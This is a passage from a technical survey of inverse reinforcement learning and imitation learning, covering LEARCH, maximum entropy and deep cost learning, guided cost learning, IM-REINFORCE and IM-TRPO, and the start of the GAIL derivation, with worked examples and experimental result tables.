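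Planning helps a learner reproduce an expert's paths. On laser data from a helicopter survey, a classifier predicted the expert's next move correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time, but the paths it produced matched the demonstrations poorly. Maximum margin planning often matched the expert's route closely on parts of the map it had not trained on.

### From weighted sums to boosted costs

If the supplied features are poor, no weighted sum of them will describe the expert's preferences. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006) therefore used ordinary classifiers or regressors to construct new features during training. Their algorithm, MMPBoost, converged slowly because it also ran the linear method inside every round to keep costs positive, as A\* requires. Its successor LEARCH (from "learning to search") avoids this step by learning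 the logarithm of the cost, which can take any value.

The idea behind both algorithms is to treat the cost of each feature vector as a separate unknown. The derivative of the objective with respect to that cost is the expert's number of visits minus the planner's. This tells the learner how to change costs along the two paths but nowhere else, so a regressor extends the changes to the rest of the feature space. One round of LEARCH works as follows:

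1. Compute the cost $e^{s(f)}$ of every state-action pair from the current log-cost $s$, and subtract the loss.
2. Find the cheapest path on each map.
3. Label the feature vectors on the planner's path $+1$ and those on the demonstrated path $-1$, weighted by the number of visits.
4. Fit a regressor $h$ to these labels.
5. Replace $s$ with $s+\alpha h$.

Suppose a driver follows 10 cells of road although a straight line across 6 cells of grass leads to the same place. Every cell starts with a cost of 1, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.2, and the loss is 0.5 on each grass cell. A regression tree can fit the labels exactly, with $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for road.

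| Rounds completed | Cost of road route | Cost of grass route | Grass route minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 7.9 |

After two rounds, the road already has a lower cost than the grass. The planner still chooses the grass because the loss lowers that route's cost during training, so a third round is needed, which widens the difference.

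The objective remains convex in the costs but not in the log-costs that LEARCH adjusts. This would not matter if the learner could change the cost of every feature vector independently. The derivative with respect to a log-cost equals the cost, which is positive, multiplied by the derivative with respect to the cost, so both derivatives are zero at the same points. The argument fails for a real regressor, which links the costs of different feature vectors. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell prove that a short enough step along the exact gradient lowers the objective, and leave the effect of approximating that gradient with a regressor to future work.

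Another difficulty is that clumsy demonstrations can push costs towards zero. If a driver uses 12 cells of road where 10 identical ones would do, every round adds 12 labels that lower the cost of road and only 10 that raise it. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell rescaled the two sets of visit counts to the same overall size, so that they cancel when the terrain is the same.

They tested LEARCH on Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle that planned its routes partly from satellite and aerial data. A person drew example routes on the images, and LEARCH turned them into a cost map. For an area of about 60 square kilometres, a team member who had not worked on the cost maps drew separate validation routes. The average loss on these was 0.551 with LEARCH and 0.675 with a hand-tuned map. Crusher then drove the same courses with different maps, and its onboard sensors scored the terrain it crossed:

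| Course and map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost of terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course 1, LEARCH | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 |
| Course 1, hand-tuned | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 |
| Course 2, LEARCH | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 |
| Course 2, hand-tuned | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 |
| Course 2, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 |

With the learned maps, Crusher took slightly longer routes, but their total cost was 23 percent lower on one course and 15 percent lower on the other. The comparison covers only these two courses, and the costs come from another hand-engineered cost function, although that one used far more detailed data.

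Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell tried linear regressors, neural networks, regression trees, and linear regressors with a few trees added as features. The last of these, which was mostly linear, gave the best results overall. The nonlinear regressors often fitted the training routes better but the validation routes worse. A larger class also makes each round slower, because the log-cost is a sum of all the regressors so far, whereas a sum of linear regressors reduces to a single set of weights.

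### Differentiating through the optimal policy

Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, compared the learner's actions with the expert's instead of comparing their paths. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest total reward the learner can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The learner computes $Q^*$ for the current reward $r_\theta$ and takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$. It then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the squared difference between these probabilities and the expert's, weighted by how often the expert visits each state.

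The gradient requires the derivative of $Q^*$, which looks awkward because changing the reward can also change the optimal policy. Neu and Szepesvári proved that, for almost every $\theta$, the derivative satisfies

$$\frac{\partial Q^*}{\partial\theta_k}(s,a)=\frac{\partial r_\theta}{\partial\theta_k}(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\frac{\partial Q^*}{\partial\theta_k}(s',a'),$$

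where $\pi$ is an optimal policy for the current reward. This is the usual equation for the value of a fixed policy, with the derivative of the reward in place of the reward. In this form, one update requires one planning problem and one policy evaluation per parameter. The formula works for any smooth reward class, but the objective is not convex even for linear rewards, since the action probabilities are S-shaped functions of the reward.

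Neu and Szepesvári also worried about how features are scaled. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee limits the length of the weight vector, so multiplying a feature by ten changes which cost functions the class contains. The *natural gradient* measures a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the parameters, so the method is largely insensitive to such rescaling.

On a 10-by-10 grid with five features and ten demonstrations of 100 steps, the natural-gradient version had an average error of 0.005, against 0.047 for Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm. With random noise added to the features, the errors were 0.016 and 0.247. The comparison favours the gradient method because it minimises this error directly, whereas max-margin matches feature expectations. All the rewards in these tests were linear.

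Neu and Szepesvári described the need to solve planning problems many times as a significant barrier. Since a small change in the reward usually changes the solution only slightly, they suggested updating the reward and the solution in parallel.

### Maximum entropy and deep networks

A deterministic planner cannot reproduce an expert whose behaviour varies. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* regards margins as highly effective when one reward is clearly better than the alternatives, and otherwise suggests a probabilistic approach. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed such an approach, *maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning*. It assumes that the expert produces a trajectory $\tau$ with probability

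$$p_\theta(\tau)=\frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\tau}e^{-c_\theta(\tau)},$$

where $c_\theta(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total cost. An extra unit of cost makes a trajectory about 2.7 times less likely. The *partition function* $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. (This form suits deterministic transitions. A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles random ones and is the starting point for generative adversarial imitation learning.)

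For linear costs, the fitted model has the highest entropy, a measure of randomness, among all distributions with the expert's feature expectations. Several distributions can match those expectations, and maximum entropy selects one of them. In the three-action example with the single basis function $f$, playing the actions with probabilities 0.9, 0 and 0.1 matches perfectly, but maximum entropy selects 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. This reduces the worst-case gap over all costs in $[-1,1]$ from 0.6 to 0.3.

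To fit the model, the learner minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations:

$$L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N c_\theta(\tau_i)+\log Z(\theta),\qquad \nabla L(\theta)=\sum_{s,a}\big(\hat\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\theta(s,a)\big)\nabla c_\theta(s,a).$$

Here $\hat\rho_E$ is the vector of average visit counts in the demonstrations, and $\rho_\theta$ is the vector of expected counts under the model. The gradient has the same structure as in maximum margin planning, except that an average over all paths replaces the planner's single path. For a linear class, $\nabla c_\theta$ is the vector of basis functions and $L$ is convex. At a minimum of $L$, if one exists, the model's feature expectations equal those of the demonstrations. The gap measured on the demonstrations is then zero for every cost in the class, which restores the link to apprenticeship learning.

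The expected counts require a planning problem at every gradient step. Dynamic programming first works backwards through the states, much like value iteration, but replaces the minimum over actions with a smooth version:

$$Q(s,a)=-c_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

Under the model, action $a$ has probability $e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$ in state $s$, and a forward pass under this policy computes the expected number of visits to each state. This pass and the backward pass that computes $Q$ and $V$ both need the transition probabilities and cover every state.

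Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. The network can be trained using the gradient formula. The difference in visit counts at each state is the error signal at the network's output, and backpropagation carries it back to the weights. Each update therefore requires solving one planning problem, however many weights there are, plus a pass through the network. On regular grid maps, convolutional layers can learn spatial features from the raw map. Wulfmeier and colleagues report results comparable to the best methods on an existing benchmark, and better results on a new benchmark in which features interact in the true reward.

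Network costs lose two properties of the linear case. First, when transitions are deterministic, the likelihood is still convex in the individual costs but not in the network's weights, so training can stop at a poor solution. Second, a zero gradient only means that the model matches the demonstrations on the derivatives $\partial c_\theta/\partial\theta_k$ at the current weights. It may not match them on other costs that the same network could represent, so the worst-case gap over the whole class may not be zero.

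A large class can also overfit the sample. If each action has its own cost and none of the five demonstrations includes the third action, the likelihood keeps rising as that action's cost goes to infinity.

### Gaussian-process costs

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, dealt with this problem by combining the maximum entropy likelihood with a preference for simple rewards. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions, in which a *kernel* sets how closely the values at two inputs are related. Apart from a small correction for numerical stability, Levine and colleagues used

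$$k(x,x')=\beta\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_j\lambda_j(x_j-x'_j)^2\Big),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are feature vectors. States with similar features receive similar rewards, and a feature whose weight $\lambda_j$ is close to zero has almost no influence.

The learner chooses reward values $u$ at $m$ selected feature vectors, the *inducing points*, and the Gaussian process fills in the reward everywhere else. The learner maximises the log-likelihood of the demonstrations plus the log-probability of $u$ and the kernel parameters. The second term is a cost regulariser that penalises complexity. The class contains highly nonlinear functions, but the learner picks a complicated one only if the demonstrations support it.

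Each step solves a planning problem to compute the likelihood and inverts an $m$-by-$m$ matrix, where $m$ is the number of inducing points. The inversion takes on the order of $m^3$ operations. On a 32-by-32 grid, that is about a billion operations if all 1,024 states are inducing points, and about a million if only 100 are. With $m$ fixed, the work of filling in the rewards grows linearly with the number of states. Learning the kernel parameters generally makes the objective non-convex, so Levine and colleagues used random restarts to avoid poor local optima.

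Their main test was a grid of coloured objects. The reward was positive within both three cells of one colour and two cells of another, negative near only the first colour, and zero elsewhere. A weighted sum of features that each concern a single colour cannot represent this reward. It would make the rewards for "near both" and "near neither" add up to the same total as those for "near the first only" and "near the second only", but here the first total is positive and the second is negative.

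The learners received between 4 and 128 demonstrations of eight steps each. Levine and colleagues repeated each test on eight random grids and also applied the learned rewards to four new grids. With 16 or more demonstrations, the Gaussian-process rewards consistently led to policies as good as those for the true reward. The linear maximum entropy method did worse even with 128 demonstrations, especially when its features were raw distances. Including up to ten irrelevant colours had little effect on the Gaussian process's results.

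In a highway simulator, the driver had to go fast but stay below twice the speed of traffic near police vehicles. With discrete features, the Gaussian process was only modestly better than earlier methods on the training highway, but much better on new ones. The linear rewards had apparently reproduced the behaviour without using the right features.

Levine and colleagues chose these tasks to be hard for linear rewards, and expected linear maximum entropy to do about as well as their method wherever good features are known. They also ran the projection algorithm, MWAL, maximum margin planning, MMPBoost and LEARCH, all of which did worse. But most of the demonstrations came from the maximum entropy model, which puts methods that assume an optimal expert at a disadvantage. Tests with human drivers gave similar results, so the advantage does not depend entirely on using demonstrations from that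 model.

### Guided cost learning

A robot arm with seven joints has too many states for dynamic programming, and its designer may not know the transition probabilities. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) avoided computing a full policy by approximating the reward around each demonstration, but their method still required a model of the dynamics. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) removed that requirement by estimating the partition function from trajectories the robot performs.

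If the robot draws $M$ trajectories from a known distribution $q$, *importance sampling* gives

$$Z(\theta)\approx\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M\frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for the robot producing some trajectories more often than others. The estimate is reliable only if $q$ resembles the model's distribution. A mismatch of 10 percent per step compounds to a factor of about 13,800 over 100 steps, and a few trajectories can then dominate the sum. The ideal $q$ is the maximum entropy model itself, which depends on the cost that the learner is still trying to find.

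Finn and colleagues therefore improved the two together:

1. Run the current controller a few times (five in the simulations) and add the trajectories to a pool.
2. Take gradient steps on the cost network, using the demonstrations and the whole pool.
3. Fit a local linear model of the dynamics to the new trajectories, and use it to improve the controller slightly under the new cost.

Neither the cost nor the controller has to converge before the other is updated. Each update needs a few seconds of robot motion and a little computation, whereas earlier methods solved a complete planning problem. (Ho and colleagues' policy-gradient method of the same year also takes small steps, but minimises the worst-case gap directly.) The objective is convex in the costs of the sampled trajectories, and hence in the parameters of a linear class, but not in the weights of a network.

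The larger cost class needed extra safeguards. With small batches, the learner could lower the cost of the demonstrations without limit and without changing the cost of the other samples, so Finn and colleagues also included the demonstrations in the estimate of $Z$. They added two regularisers: a smoothness penalty on abrupt changes in the cost's slope along a trajectory, and a penalty on demonstrations whose cost fails to fall steadily towards the goal. In a simulated task where an arm had to insert a peg into a hole, a cost network with about 16,000 parameters learned from only 20 demonstrations. Without the smoothness penalty, the arm failed the task.

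A real PR2 robot was given two tasks, placing a plate in a dish rack and pouring almonds into a cup that it located by camera. People guided the arm through 20 demonstrations for the plate and 30 for the almonds. The comparison method, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, also estimates $Z$ from samples but does not adapt the sampling distribution. The pouring score is the percentage of 15 almonds that landed in the cup.

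| Task and cost class | Relative entropy method | Guided cost learning | Learned cost, new controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, no hidden layers | 0% | 0% | not tested |

On the pouring task, the simpler cost failed completely with the same algorithm, which is direct evidence in favor of a larger cost class. The plate task required little interaction, with 90 five-second trajectories, or seven and a half minutes of motion.

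The last column shows the robot's success when it reused a learned cost to train a controller for a new target position. For pouring, success fell to 34 percent. Continuing to learn the cost while practising at the new position worked much better, probably because the extra trajectories showed how that position differed from the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues concluded that for complex tasks the network explains the demonstrations only locally, and that a designer may do best to keep the controller and discard the cost. They also tried learning a cost directly from camera pixels, but this failed because the problem was too underdetermined with that class of costs.

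## Policy gradients on the worst-case cost, 2016

Like guided cost learning, the method of Ho and colleagues alternates between updating the cost and slightly improving the policy, but its objective is the worst-case gap $\delta_{\mathcal C}(\pi_\theta,\pi_E)$. It lowers this gap by gradient descent on the parameters $\theta$ of the learner's policy $\pi_\theta$, which can be the weights of a neural network. A policy network can have far fewer parameters than the task has states, whereas LPAL needs a variable for every state-action pair.

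### The gradient of the worst-case gap

The gap looks awkward to differentiate, because the worst cost changes whenever the policy does. To first order, however, this change has no effect. Let $c^*$ be the worst cost at the current parameters $\theta_0$, and hold it fixed while $\theta$ varies. The gap is a maximum over the whole class, so it is never smaller than $\eta^{c^*}(\pi_\theta)-\eta^{c^*}(\pi_E)$, and the two are equal at $\theta_0$. Their difference therefore has a minimum at $\theta_0$, where its gradient, if it exists, is zero. Since the expert's cost does not depend on $\theta$, the gap has the same gradient at $\theta_0$ as the learner's expected cost under $c^*$, which is

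$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\,Q^{c^*}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Here $Q^{c}(s,a)$ is the expected total cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi_\theta$ afterwards. This sum is the ordinary *policy gradient*, which reinforcement learning uses when the cost is known. Stepping against this gradient makes actions with a high long-run cost less likely. The expert affects the step only by determining which cost is worst.

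The argument requires some cost in the class to attain the supremum, and Ho and colleagues consider only classes where one does. Both linear classes from 2004 and 2007 qualify, because their weights form a closed and bounded set. The class of all real-valued costs doesn't qualify, because scaling up a cost that separates the learner from the expert increases the difference without limit, so the gap is infinite unless the learner matches the expert exactly. The gap can also have a kink where several costs tie for the worst. In Syed and Schapire's class, this happens when two basis functions tie for the largest excess cost, and a step that lowers one excess may raise the other.

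In the three-action example with basis functions $g$ and $f$, a learner that starts by playing each action with probability one third has feature expectations $(0.33, 0.33)$. The expert's are $(0.6, 0.1)$, so the gap is 0.35 and the worst weights are $(-0.75, 0.66)$. These weights give a cost of $-0.75$ on the first action, 0 on the second and 0.66 on the third. If the action probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta_a}$, one gradient step of size 1 changes them to 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, and the gap falls to 0.24. The learner then computes the worst cost again. The weights have length 1 however small the gap is, so the gradient does not shrink as the learner approaches the expert, and the step size must decrease to avoid overshooting.

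### IM-REINFORCE

Ho and colleagues' simpler algorithm, IM-REINFORCE, estimates this gradient from trajectories. It takes its name from REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that does the same for a known cost. Given the demonstrations and some initial parameters, it repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the trajectories.
2. Find the cost $\hat c$ in the class for which the average total over these trajectories exceeds the average over the demonstrations by the most.
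3. At every recorded step, add up the discounted $\hat c$ costs from there to the end of the trajectory. This sum is an estimate of $Q^{\hat c}(s,a)$.
4. Multiply each sum by $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ and average the results, with discounting, to estimate the gradient.
5. Move $\theta$ a small distance against the gradient.

Only step 1 interacts with the environment, and it removes the need to know the transition probabilities. Only step 2 uses the demonstrations, and the remaining steps are plain REINFORCE with $\hat c$ as the cost. Unlike the max-margin algorithm, IM-REINFORCE takes only one gradient step per cost function and returns a single policy instead of a mixture.

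The algorithm's weakness is that its gradient estimate has a very high variance, because each sum in step 3 depends on every random event in the rest of the trajectory. Ho and colleagues warn that the algorithm converges very slowly and can diverge if the steps are reasonably large.

### IM-TRPO

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) had shown in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO) how to take larger steps for a known cost without making the policy worse. Ho and colleagues extended TRPO to the worst-case gap and called the result IM-TRPO.

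Start with one fixed cost $c$ and the current policy $\pi_0$. The *advantage* $A^c(s,a)$ is $Q^c(s,a)$ minus its average over the actions of $\pi_0$ in state $s$. A negative advantage means that the action costs less than usual. Any other policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\eta^c(\pi)=\eta^c(\pi_0)+\sum_s\rho_\pi(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)A^c(s,a),$$

where $\rho_\pi(s)$ is the discounted number of visits to state $s$. This equation is exact, but it requires the visits of a policy that the learner has not yet run. Let $L^c(\pi)$ be the same expression with the visits of $\pi_0$ instead. Schulman and colleagues proved that the error is limited:

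$$\eta^c(\pi)\le M^c(\pi)=L^c(\pi)+K\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad K=\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The *KL divergence* $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same, and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage. (Ho and colleagues give the constant with a 2 in place of the 4, but the practical algorithm does not use it.)

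The function $M^c$ is a *majoriser* of the expected cost $\eta^c$, meaning that $M^c(\pi)\ge\eta^c(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$, with equality at $\pi_0$. If $\pi_1$ minimises $M^c$, then $\eta^c(\pi_1)\le M^c(\pi_1)\le M^c(\pi_0)=\eta^c(\pi_0)$, so the new policy is at least as good as the old one.

To extend this to a whole class, Ho and colleagues assume that every cost in it lies between $-C_{\max}$ and $C_{\max}$. No advantage can then exceed $2C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and with this value for $\epsilon$ the same $K$ works for every cost. Subtracting $\eta^c(\pi_E)$ from both sides and taking the supremum gives

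$$\delta_{\mathcal C}(\pi,\pi_E)\le\sup_{c\in\mathcal C}\big[L^c(\pi)-\eta^c(\pi_E)\big]+K\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The KL term does not depend on the cost, so it stays outside the supremum. The two sides are equal at $\pi_0$ because they are equal there for each cost. A supremum of majorisers therefore majorises the supremum, so a policy that minimises the right-hand side cannot have a larger gap than $\pi_0$. The argument does not require linear costs, and it depends on the size of the class only through $C_{\max}$.

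As a practical rule, the bound is far too cautious. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $C_{\max}=1$, $K$ is about 7.9 million. Total costs then range from $-100$ to 100, and a new policy that lowers the first term by 1 is worthwhile only if its KL divergence from the old one stays below about $10^{-7}$ in every state. Ho and colleagues therefore made the same two changes as Schulman and colleagues. They replaced the penalty with a fixed limit $\Delta$, and the maximum over states with an average over the states that $\pi_0$ visits:

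$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{c\in\mathcal C}\big[L^c(\pi_\theta)-\eta^c(\pi_E)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \overline D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le\Delta.$$

Limiting the average instead of the maximum is a heuristic, so the proof that the gap never rises does not cover IM-TRPO as people run it. In Schulman and colleagues' experiments, the two limits worked about equally well.

Solving this smaller problem involves many trial values of $\theta$, each with its own worst cost. Running the policy afresh for each one would be expensive, so IM-TRPO reuses the trajectories from $\pi_0$ and weights each recorded action by how much more or less likely it has become. Writing $\mathbb E_\pi$ for a sum over state-action pairs weighted by the occupancy measure of $\pi$, the objective becomes

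$$\sup_{c\in\mathcal C}\ \mathbb E_{\pi_0}[c]-\mathbb E_{\pi_E}[c]+\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}-1\right)Q^c(s,a)\right].$$

In the three-action example, changing the action probabilities from equal to 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26 gives each recorded use of the first action a weight of 1.25 and each use of the third a weight of 0.78. Only these weights depend on $\theta$, so the learner can search for the new worst cost without sampling the environment again.

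### Finding the worst cost

For a linear class, the search takes one line of algebra. Let $m(s,a)$ be the vector of expected totals of the $k$ basis functions after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi_0$. Then $Q^{c_w}(s,a)=w\cdot m(s,a)$, and every term in the objective is a product with $w$. Collect what multiplies $w$ into one vector:

$$v(\theta)=\mu(\pi_0)-\mu(\pi_E)+\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}-1\right)m(s,a)\right],\qquad \hat w=\frac{v(\theta)}{\|v(\theta)\|_2}.$$

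For weights of length at most 1, $\hat w$ is the worst choice for the same reason as in Abbeel and Ng's setting, and the objective is the length of $v(\theta)$. For Syed and Schapire's class, the worst cost is the basis function with the largest entry in $v(\theta)$. At $\theta=\theta_0$, the ratios are all 1, the last term is zero, and $\hat w$ is the weight vector that IM-REINFORCE uses.

A neural network has no such formula. Linear weights factor out of the averages, so a single vector of $k$ numbers contains everything the learner needs from the trajectories. A network's weights don't factor out, because they pass through nonlinear functions that vary with the state-action pair. The quantity to maximise is then generally a non-concave function of the weights, and the learner has to use gradient steps, which may end at a cost that is not the worst. In that case, the policy gradient is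 no longer the gradient of the gap, and the difference the learner measures understates the gap on its own data.

For some nonlinear classes, the worst-case cost can still be computed exactly. Kim and Park (2018), in *Imitation Learning via Kernel Mean Embedding*, build costs from a kernel, which measures how similar two state-action pairs are. The worst-case cost of a pair is then proportional to its average similarity to the learner's pairs minus its average similarity to the expert's. With a Gaussian kernel, any two different occupancy measures have different expected costs under at least one function in the class.

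This method takes a lot of computation because finding the cost of one pair means comparing it with all the others. With 50,000 pairs in a batch, the number Ho and Ermon used for their harder tasks, one iteration takes about 2.5 billion comparisons. Kim and Park also derived the importance-weighted version and used it to make several policy updates from one set of trajectories. When the cost function was a neural network, reusing trajectories this way often made training unstable.

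Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, kept the linear formula but used a neural network to learn the basis functions during training, for example by predicting the next state. A second network estimates $m(s,a)$, whose entries are called *successor features*. On each of ten simulated control tasks, the learner received a single demonstration without the expert's actions. Its average score, scaled by the expert's, was 16 percent higher than those of competing methods. However, the formula finds the worst cost only among weighted sums of the current features, and Jain and colleagues can only conjecture that the true reward is such a sum.

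### Local minima in theory and in the experiments

Ho and colleagues formally guarantee convergence to a local minimum of the gap. Even this is optimistic for gradient methods in general, because they may stop at any point where the gradient is zero. Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, proved global convergence under extra conditions on the cost class. A local minimum can have a positive gap, so the learner may do worse than the expert even when the class contains the true cost. The older algorithms reach the global minimum, but only with a planner that solves every problem accurately. Ho and colleagues point out that these algorithms lose even a local guarantee when planning is approximate.

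Ho and colleagues compared IM-REINFORCE with LPAL, which finds the global minimum, on 64-by-64 grids. Each region of the grid had its own cost basis function, and moves failed 30 percent of the time. Across different numbers of demonstrations, IM-REINFORCE achieved at least 98 percent of LPAL's performance. On a larger grid with 65,536 states, IM-REINFORCE took about 4 minutes, and its running time varied much less from one expert to another than LPAL's did.

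This result provides little evidence about neural network policies. The policy on the grids had a separate parameter for every state and action, so it could change its occupancy measure in any direction the environment allowed. The gap is convex in the occupancy measure because it is a maximum of linear functions of that measure. With such a policy, every local minimum is therefore global, provided the learner has some chance of reaching each state, as the random moves ensured here. This guarantee does not hold for a network with fewer parameters. The grid experiment also computed its gradients exactly from known transition probabilities, which removed the noise that hampers IM-REINFORCE elsewhere.

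The other experiments used network policies and sampled trajectories. One was a navigation task from Levine and Koltun, in which an agent moves around a plane with one rewarding region and four to avoid. IM-TRPO consistently matched the expert's true cost, whether the demonstrations were globally or only locally optimal. Levine and Koltun's method did equally well, but it needs the derivatives of the dynamics. The basis functions in this task, 25 evenly spaced bumps and a penalty on large actions, describe the true cost well, so the experiment tests the optimisation rather than the choice of cost-function class.

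In a second environment, an agent had to capture moving targets of some colours and avoid others. Its observations had 27, 52 or 102 features, depending on the number of sensors, and the true cost was again a weighted sum of the learner's basis functions. From 25 demonstrations of 500 steps each, IM-TRPO imitated the experts almost perfectly at every observation size, while IM-REINFORCE did much worse. Training took 100 iterations of 50 trajectories each, or up to 2.5 million environment steps. Each iteration took 8 to 9 seconds, the same as ordinary TRPO with a known cost, so searching for the worst cost in a linear class added almost no time.

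The most realistic test was a highway simulator, also from Levine and Koltun, with human demonstrations of three driving styles. Their method used the full state of the road and a model of the dynamics, but IM-TRPO had neither. Its policy received 610 numbers describing simulated rangefinder readings and the car's own motion over five time steps, and it trained on 10 million state-action pairs per style. The times in the table are how long the car spent within two car lengths of another car.

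| Measure and style | Human | IM-TRPO | Levine and Koltun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h), aggressive | 158.2 | 147.8 | 158.1 |
| Speed (km/h), evasive | 149.5 | 110.4 | 150.1 |
| Speed (km/h), tailgating | 115.3 | 97.6 | 97.5 |
| Time behind (s), aggressive | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Time behind (s), evasive | 4.5 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| Time behind (s), tailgating | 99.5 | 71.4 | 111.0 |
| Time in front (s), aggressive | 16.7 | 9.2 | 12.5 |
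| Time in front (s), evasive | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Time in front (s), tailgating | 7.0 | 12.3 | 0.0 |

Ho and colleagues describe the learned driving as qualitatively and quantitatively similar to the demonstrations. The ordering of the styles supports this, since the tailgater spends by far the most time behind other cars and the aggressive driver is the fastest. The individual figures match less closely. The evasive human drove fast while keeping clear of traffic, but IM-TRPO kept clear by driving 26 percent more slowly. Its aggressive driver spent little more than half as long in front of other cars as the human did, and its tailgater spent 28 percent less time behind them. Levine and Koltun's method came closer to the human in six of the nine comparisons. Human driving has no true cost to score against, so nobody can say how much these differences matter, or whether they come from the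 limited observations, the cost class or a poor local minimum.

### Where linear classes fall short

Ho and Ermon soon ran IM-TRPO with both linear classes on harder simulated robots, as baselines for their own method. The table gives average rewards, so higher is better. The learners had 25 short demonstrations on each task except the humanoid, where they had 240.

| Task | Random actions | Expert | Abbeel and Ng's class | Syed and Schapire's class |
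|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 14 | 3,571 | 3,331 | 3,459 |
| Walker | 1 | 6,717 | 4,368 | 4,688 |
| Half-cheetah | −282 | 4,463 | 502 | 870 |
| Ant | −70 | 4,228 | −5,122 | −3,271 |
| Humanoid | 123 | 9,575 | 5,192 | 5,146 |

The one-legged hopper came close to its expert, but the four-legged ant did far worse than random movement. More demonstrations did not help. With four, the ant scored −2,053 under Abbeel and Ng's class, and the half-cheetah also did better with four than with 25 under both classes. Ho and Ermon blame the cost classes, which in their view rarely allow faithful imitation without very carefully designed basis functions. Final scores alone cannot confirm this, because a learner may also fail by getting stuck at a large gap. A small gap with a terrible score would show that the class was at fault, but the results do not include the gaps.

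Ho and colleagues had already identified the choice of cost class as the problem they left open. Their derivation allows any class with bounded costs and an attainable supremum, but they used only linear classes in their experiments. They compared their approach to a generative adversarial network, in which the policy produces state-action pairs and the cost function is its adversary. They suggested that a class large enough to distinguish any two occupancy measures would "open up the possibility of exact imitation".

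## Allowing every cost function: generative adversarial imitation learning, 2016

Ho and Ermon enlarged the cost class to include every function of state and action. The worst-case gap over this class is infinite unless the learner matches the expert exactly, so they added a cost regulariser $\psi$, a convex function that assigns each cost function a penalty, possibly infinite. They then derived a description of the policy a learner would reach by inferring a cost under this penalty and then optimising it. The description does not involve the inferred cost, and it led to an algorithm called *generative adversarial imitation learning*, or GAIL.

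### Learning a cost and then optimising it

The derivation starts from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The *causal entropy* of a policy, $H(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi[-\log\pi(a\mid s)]$, adds up the randomness of its action choices, with discounting. It leaves out the randomness of the environment. A learner that also maximised the environment's randomness would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

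The first stage infers a cost:

$$\tilde c\in\arg\max_{c}\Big[-\psi(c)+\min_{\pi}\big(\eta^c(\pi)-H(\pi)\big)-\eta^c(\pi_E)\Big].$$

The first stage is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a cost $\tilde c$ that is low for the expert and high for other policies, after subtracting each policy's entropy from its cost. The second stage is reinforcement learning, which finds the policy $\tilde\pi$ that minimises $\eta^{\tilde c}(\pi)-H(\pi)$, the policy's expected cost under $\tilde c$ minus its entropy.

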